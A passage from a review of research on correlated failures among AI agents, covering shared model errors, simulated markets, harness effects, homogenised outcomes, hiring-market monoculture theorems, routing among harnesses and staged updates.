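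Random choice is a low baseline, because good multiple-choice questions include one tempting wrong answer, and any two models may choose it without having learned it from the same source. Errors in the answer key could also make good models look alike, because they would agree on the true answer and the study would count that as a shared mistake. The 60% can't be used as r in the formulas above, since it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

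The finding that better models share more errors may not hold for code. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models differed more in how they failed. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a Z of 0.80, while pairs of weak models reached 2.40. Both results can be true, because the first concerns which wrong answer a model chooses and the second concerns which tests a program fails.

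### Model agents in a simulated market

Because trades affect one another in a way that test answers don't, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied models as traders in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each would buy or sell. For each model, they fitted a line that predicts its order from the gap between the asset's price and its true value. They then correlated the prediction errors across all 21 pairs of models.

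The pair's average capability predicted this correlation, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by a knowledge test or by human preference votes, but having the same provider did not (p = 0.28 and 0.39). Averaging over more models could not reduce the variance of their unexplained behaviour below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5.

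Capability predicted the correlation better than provider did, but the test of provider was very weak. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so whichever seven formed the 21 pairs, only three pairs were from the same company. The pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in six of them, which makes the p-values for capability too small.

The unexplained behaviour may include sensible responses, because the scenarios also varied recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. Two capable models that responded sensibly to the same trend would count as correlated. Weaker models may answer more erratically, and that random noise would lower their correlation with every other model.

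In a separate simulation, Ross and colleagues tested three models, one at a time, by putting copies of each into a market with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. For all three models, the price followed the true value more closely as the model's share of the traders rose, so acting alike was useful while the traders had accurate information.

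The researchers then gave all the agents market commentary claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. With only model agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. All three models had always traded in the right direction with neutral commentary, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 now did so only 42% of the time.

Much of this failure came from the shared input. Ross and colleagues distinguish behaviour shared within a model family from behaviour that everyone shares because of common conditions, such as the same news. Mixing model families would reduce the first kind but not the second. The simulation did not test this, because each market contained only one model. It also left out other assets, traders who learn from one another, institutional limits on trading, and changes in how easily people can buy and sell. Ross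 and colleagues varied the share of model agents but not the total number of traders, so they derived the floor on collective error from the 64 scenarios and the formula, not from simulating increasingly large markets.

### What the harness adds

A shared harness can make agents fail together even if they use different models. Suppose a harness cuts off long files, which makes 2% of tasks impossible. If two agents with different models each fail 5% of all tasks, including the impossible ones, and their other failures are independent, the correlation between their failures is 0.39. Ghanem lists the harness, its system prompts and its sources of information as things agents can share besides the model, and warns that a flaw in any of these would appear in every agent that uses it.

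There is good evidence that harnesses have characteristic ways of failing. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares three harnesses with the same two models. Agents in Goose mostly failed through faulty reasoning, and stopped when stuck. Agents in OpenHands often ran out of turns or failed at verification, and agents in OpenCode often ran out of time. The pattern was similar with both models. Part of it comes from the settings, since OpenCode had no turn limit in this test and a stuck agent could only run out of time. The pattern also describes how agents failed, not which tasks they failed, and two agents can both run out of time on completely different tasks.

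Studies that compare average scores usually find that the model affects the score more than the harness does. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), 12 models in one harness differed by up to 16.8 percentage points, while changing the harness around one model moved the score by 4.9 to 7.2 points. *MedicalHarness* (2026) attributes 36% to 73% of the variation in results to the model, depending on the environment, and 5% to 25% to the harness. These shares are hard to generalise, since *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that the ranking of harnesses changes with the model and the task. None of these figures measures shared failure, because harnesses with equal scores can fail on different tasks.

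*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for failure modes, specific errors that recur across tasks, in 22 combinations of model and harness. Two of the three pairs that used different versions of a model in the same harness shared a failure mode, as did two of the six pairs that used the same model in different harnesses. Of the other 181 pairs, 26 did. This suggests that shared parts matter, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing a harness, because 102 of those 181 pairs also shared one. The search also chose new tasks for each agent as it ran, so agents with the same weakness may never have faced the same test.

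The most useful data come from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). Its benchmark has 280 chains of 20 programming requests, and the agent builds each request on its own earlier code. Ten models ran in one harness. All ten failed on 16% of the chains and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If the models had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one such chain. Cuadron and Gupta also ran four of the models in three other harnesses on 58 of the chains.

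Changing the harness left the outcome the same in 67% to 90% of the chains, depending on the model and harness. When an agent failed in both harnesses, it first failed at the same request in 139 of 264 cases. The published counts are enough to calculate r for each comparison.

| What two agents share | Chains | Correlation between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 58 | 0.45 to 0.80, average about 0.6 |
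| Harness only | 280 | somewhere between about 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Neither | 58 | not published |

The range in the second row is so wide because the paper reports only how many chains all ten models failed or completed, not how the rest were distributed. Without the third row, we can't tell how much of the 0.6 comes from the base model and how much from chains that almost any agent would fail. Even repeated runs of the same agent would not agree perfectly, so 0.6 may be close to the highest value possible.

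These results are the best sign so far that agents with the same base model keep failing on the same tasks when the harness changes. They don't show that sharing a harness adds little to the overlap in failures, because that requires comparing different models in the same harness with different models in different harnesses. The 58 chains include four models, each run in four harnesses, and Cuadron and Gupta have released the records of every run, so anyone could make this comparison.

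Even then, the answer would apply to harnesses that separate teams built by hand. Harnesses from a converged search share an ancestor and may share most of their code, including its faults. None of these studies measures correlated failures among harnesses from an automated search.

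## What happens when one design is deployed many times

A fault in a winning design does little harm if only one team uses the design. A narrow search leads to a monoculture only if different teams run similar searches and get similar winners, and other developers then copy those winners and deploy them widely. There is good evidence that deployed agents share a few base models, but little evidence that these steps happen.

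### From a narrow search to wide deployment

Teams that search for agent designs use similar ingredients. Many recent coding experiments used SWE-bench, Polyglot or Terminal-Bench, and the proposers mostly came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The choice of proposer has a large effect on results. In *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote agents with each of 51 Python frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made parts for harnesses. Agents written by Claude Opus solved about twice as many tasks as those written by a GPT model, although both sets ran on the same base model. Teams with the same proposer may therefore end up with similar strengths and faults, but the experiment did not compare the agents' designs.

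Agents found by separate searches can also fail on the same tasks if the searches used the same benchmark. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies several classifiers trained on one dataset. Some mistakes come from random choices during training, and repeated training can keep the classifiers from all making them. Others occur because the data contain no example of a rare case, and every classifier may get that case wrong however often training is repeated. The same reasoning applies to searches over agents. If a certain kind of task makes up 1% of real work, a random benchmark of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and ten searches on that benchmark would all share the gap. With 500 tasks, the chance of a gap falls below 1%.

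Evidence that separate searches find similar winners is weak. In the Core War experiment, the champions of 96 independent runs became slightly more alike in behaviour. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) finds that the same combinations of design decisions recur across existing harnesses, but it makes no causal claim. Common needs could explain the pattern as well as copying could. A direct test would compare the winners of searches that different teams ran independently, but none of the studies here does this.

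Copying is hard to measure. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) counts more than 100 open-source frameworks on GitHub, with over 70,000 forks, which are copies that other developers can modify. Many forks never run in a real product, and the count gives no information on harnesses from automated searches.

The figures on deployment are much stronger:

- **Base models.** Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini.
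- **Coding agents.** Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot account for more than 80% of adoption in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), which sees early signs of a winner-takes-all market.
- **Frameworks.** The top five of the 51 frameworks in *ADK Arena* account for over 93% of downloads.

Download counts include automated installations, so they exaggerate how many developers chose a framework. Two agents on the same framework can also have very different prompts and control flow. These figures show how far a fault could spread, but they don't show that automated search has contributed to the concentration, because they describe products that people designed.

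None of these works documents a case in which a widely used design found by automated search failed in many places at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, among six failure modes, and present it as a risk to test for. For now, the link between narrow search and shared failure in deployment is a plausible inference.

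### How a better ranking can make every firm worse off

A shared design can lower the quality of decisions even without a sudden failure. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this for firms that compete to hire the same people.

For example, suppose two firms each hire one person from three applicants, two strong and one weak. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest applicant on its ranking who is still available. A firm's own ranking puts the weak applicant first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. Both firms can instead use the same ranking from a software company. It never puts the weak applicant first, but puts them second 56% of the time and last 44%. Every ranking orders the two strong applicants at random.

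The table gives a firm's chance of hiring a strong applicant.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 74% | 70% |
| The shared ranking | 89% | 72% |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and each gets a strong applicant 72% of the time, compared with 74% if neither had adopted it. With the shared ranking, the firm that chooses first always gets a strong applicant, but the other firm has to take the second applicant on the same list, who is strong only 44% of the time. With separate rankings, the firm that chooses second gets a strong applicant 68% of the time, because it has its own information and because its competitor sometimes takes the weak one.

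The general theorem needs two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top applicant on either list is on average better than the second applicant on that list. The other is that a firm choosing second does better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate shared ranking that both firms will adopt even though their combined outcome is worse.

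The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. In one case with three applicants, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four applicants, each firm's expected gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking has no effect. A shared ranking that is much more accurate than the alternatives leaves everyone better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve drastically when firms take account of their competitors instead of simply following the shared ranking.

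The result depends on firms wanting the same applicants, so it does not apply to most agents. If two companies use the same harness to repair their own software, neither takes anything from the other. It could apply to agents that search a common pool, as when two security teams check the same open-source library for faults. A somewhat weaker agent with different habits might then add more than a second copy of the best agent, which would mostly find the same faults as the first.

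### When every system rejects the same person

A shared system can also concentrate its mistakes on the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation. They measure it by comparing how often all k systems fail the same person with how often this would happen if their failures were independent:

H = P(all k systems fail the person) / (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k),

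where p₁ to p_k are the failure rates of the individual systems. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, all three reject the same person in 0.1% of cases. If all three use one model, this happens in 10% of cases, so H is 100. The average failure rate is the same, so a test of each lender's accuracy would not reveal the difference.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components leads to more homogeneous outcomes. In one experiment, they used US census data to train models to predict things like employment, income and health insurance. The models were trained on data about either the same people or different people from the same population. Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing training data generally made outcomes more homogeneous, while error rates were nearly identical. There were exceptions, partly because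 cases in which every model fails are rare and their number varies a lot between runs. Homogenisation was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on CLIP, a shared image model. On text, how the researchers adapted the shared model mattered more than how much of it they kept. One method left 99.92% of its parameters unchanged, yet the outcomes were about as homogeneous as when the researchers adjusted all of them. Counting the parts two agents share is therefore a poor way to estimate how often they will fail together. These were small models from before 2023, and the systems performed different tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current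 agents.

When many agents share a design, the people at risk are those with unusual needs. If every insurer's agent uses the same harness and it misreads one type of medical record, patients with such records will have trouble with every insurer and won't be able to avoid it by switching.

### Objections to the monoculture worry

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people have exaggerated the danger of monoculture. It examines three objections: that monoculture excludes people, affects their ability to improve their prospects, and wastes information. Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the hiring theorem.

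They reject the argument from exclusion. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people are left without a job whether the firms use one ranking or 90. Separate rankings don't guarantee anyone a place. An applicant whom all 90 firms rank second could still be left without a job if each firm has a different favourite. A shared ranking may make a particular group more or less likely to miss out, depending on how biased the available rankings are.

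This reply works for jobs because their number is fixed and each person takes only one, but it does not work for most services that agents provide. When an agent misreads one patient's record, no other patient gets a correct result in exchange. Using several different agents can reduce the total number of people who go without a correct result, because more people could find an agent that works for them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that settings without scarce places are different, such as film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor.

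A single ranking could both help and hurt people's ability to improve their prospects. It gives a rejected applicant fewer fresh chances, but it also reduces the advantage of those who have the means to send many applications. A trick that raises an applicant's score without improving the applicant works everywhere the ranking is used, although an applicant facing many rankings could still tailor a trick to one firm. Hedden and Raghavan find these considerations inconclusive. For agents, the equivalent of such a trick is an attack, and sharing one design is more worrying because an attacker who finds a text that misleads a popular harness can use it against every company that runs that harness.

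Hedden and Raghavan take the argument about information most seriously. In their simulations of hiring, each of 1,000 applicants had a true value, and each firm saw an estimate of it with some random error. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate, but firms did best when they shared the average of all the separate estimates. They therefore accept the objection only when the shared algorithm is roughly as good as each of the alternatives. A single algorithm that combines all the alternatives uses all their information in every decision.

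Shared ratings can also reduce exploration. If the first few users of a good new harness have bad luck with it and everyone sees their ratings, people may stop trying it. If separate groups have their own ratings, some will probably keep using it and learn how good it is. Hedden and Raghavan prove that when everyone always picks what currently looks best, separate groups are more likely than a single group with shared information to identify the better of two options over a long enough period. In a second simulation, with 100 applicants and 200 rounds of hiring, separate information again did better than one equally good shared source, and pooled information produced the best hires overall. Small amounts of deliberate experimentation can also remove much of the problem.

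Agents are harder to combine than scores. Ten existing estimates are easy to average, but combining ten agents may mean running all of them on every task and deciding which answer to trust. The simulations also favour separate systems by assuming that their errors are independent. Agents built on the same base model often fail on the same tasks, so a varied set of them would add less new information than separate systems do in the simulations.

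The three objections also leave out the most important danger for safety, a rare event that breaks every copy at once. A combined algorithm could have the best average results and still fail this way. The argument that pooled information beats variety therefore isn't enough to decide how many designs a hospital or a power company should use.

### When acting alike is useful

Some tasks require agents to make the same choice without consulting each other, such as using the same message format, while others require them to make different choices. For example, if thousands of agents all start their daily updates at midnight, they may overload the server.

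Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some players earned a reward for matching another player's answer, others earned one for giving a different answer, and a third group only had to give a valid answer. The table shows how often two copies of the same model gave the same answer.

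| Reward for | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 31% | 72% |
| Different answers | 3.5% | 27% |

Like people, the models adjusted to the rewards, which Ballestero and colleagues call strategic monoculture. They were better than people at giving matching answers but much worse at giving different ones. Two players who each picked a letter at random would match only about 4% of the time. The need for an obscure answer often appeared in the models' written reasoning, yet two copies still gave the same answer nearly eight times as often as two people did.

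Pairing different models reduced agreement in every condition, so it helped when players had to differ and hurt when they had to match. Raising the temperature had the same two effects. Telling the model to list many valid answers and then pick one at random also helped, without a change of model. A harness could go further and use an ordinary random number generator, or give each copy its own time slot. So different designs aren't always needed to keep copies from choosing the same option.

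These tests used single questions with no communication, while real agents can often exchange messages. The results still suggest that identical agents are an advantage in some jobs. In the earlier market simulation, trading agents also kept prices closer to their true value when their information was accurate. A company that replaces a uniform set of agents with a varied one could lose some of this coordination.

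### Routing tasks among several harnesses

A company can keep several designs in use by sending each task to the one most likely to solve it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built the search around this idea in *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches for Agent Harness Optimization*. Two branches start with the same harnesses and practice tasks. After each round, the system compares each branch's five best harnesses. If clearly more of one branch's harnesses solve a task, only that branch keeps it. The system drops tasks that all ten harnesses solve. Each branch also keeps its own notes on which changes have worked. After the search, a language model reads each new task and picks one of the two winning harnesses to run.

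The table shows the share of new tasks solved.

| Tasks and base model | Meta-Harness | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash | 46.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 66.0 |

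The router beat Meta-Harness in all four settings, but it clearly beat the better single branch only in mathematics with Gemini. In the other three settings, the router and the better branch differed by one task. Much of the improvement therefore came from finding better harnesses. Routing is still useful in practice because a company can't know in advance which branch will do better on new tasks.

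Dividing the practice tasks seems to have helped. With Gemini, the full method reached 62.0%, while two ordinary searches and a router reached 51.0%. The search used 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens as Meta-Harness, and Dong and colleagues ran few repeated evaluations, so some of the gain could come from the larger budget or from luck.

The Gemini results also give a rare estimate of how often two harnesses from one search fail together. Of 200 new problems, both harnesses solved 94, only the first solved 18, only the second solved 22, and neither solved 66. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 37 problems. The correlation between their failures is 0.59, close to the average of about 0.6 for hand-built harnesses that share a base model. The two experiments used different tasks, so the match may be a coincidence. But the two harnesses shared most of their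 failures even though the search was designed to make its branches differ.

In *Object-Oriented Harness*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) evolved a family of specialised harnesses that inherit code from a common base. They grouped practice tasks by what the tasks require of an agent and wrote a variant for each group. They then tested the family on new tasks, running each method three times.

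| Benchmark | Starting harness | Best single evolved harness | Router over the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 61.6 | 64.2 | 77.4 |
| Workspace-Bench (files and applications) | 25.5 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| Toolathlon-GYM (tool use) | 31.2 | 36.2 | 37.5 |

The gain over a single evolved harness is large on business workflows and small on the other two. On Workspace-Bench it is well within the variation between runs. Routing also needs two runs on many tasks, which the scores don't reflect. The starting harness attempts each task first, and the router then either keeps that result or runs a specialised harness. The extra run only takes time and money in a test environment, but on a live system the first run might already have sent an email or changed a record.

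Both methods are designed to raise scores, and neither is a good safeguard against shared failure, because all the harnesses in each system use the same base model. In Li and colleagues' family, a fault in the common code can also affect every variant that inherits that code.

### Mixed providers and staged updates

Using models from several providers partly reduces the correlation between failures that remains when only the harnesses differ. It also protects against an outage or a bad update at one company. In the tests of independently written programs, groups of programs from different models gained more from majority voting than groups from a single model, though much less than they would have if their failures had been independent.

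The main drawback of deploying varied designs is the extra testing. A harness can be safer with one model and less safe with another, so three models in two harnesses make six systems to evaluate. Providers also use different message formats, so Huang and colleagues had to build a translation layer to run all 51 frameworks on the same model.

More designs also give attackers more to attack. Suppose each design independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious security hole. With one design, there is a 10% chance that every copy has a hole. With three designs, the chance that all of them have one falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does rises to 27%. Using three designs therefore helps if the aim is to keep some agents working, but it hurts if every agent can read the same confidential database, because a single hole is enough to expose the whole database. A router adds another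 weak point, since an attacker might word a task so that it goes to the least secure harness.

A company can reduce the risk without permanently maintaining several designs by releasing updates in stages. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar approach for testing groups of agents, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the agents' exposure to real consequences. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that each handle 20 tasks a day, and a new version of the harness fails badly on one task in 1,000. Updating all the agents would cause about 200 failures on the first day. Updating 100 of them would cause about two, which may be enough to stop the release if somebody is checking the results.

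The disadvantage of staging is that security fixes also reach most agents later. Staging cannot catch a fault that the old and new versions share, or one that appears only after the update has reached everyone. None of the studies here measures how much staging reduces shared failures among agents, so the argument for it relies on this arithmetic and on general engineering practice.
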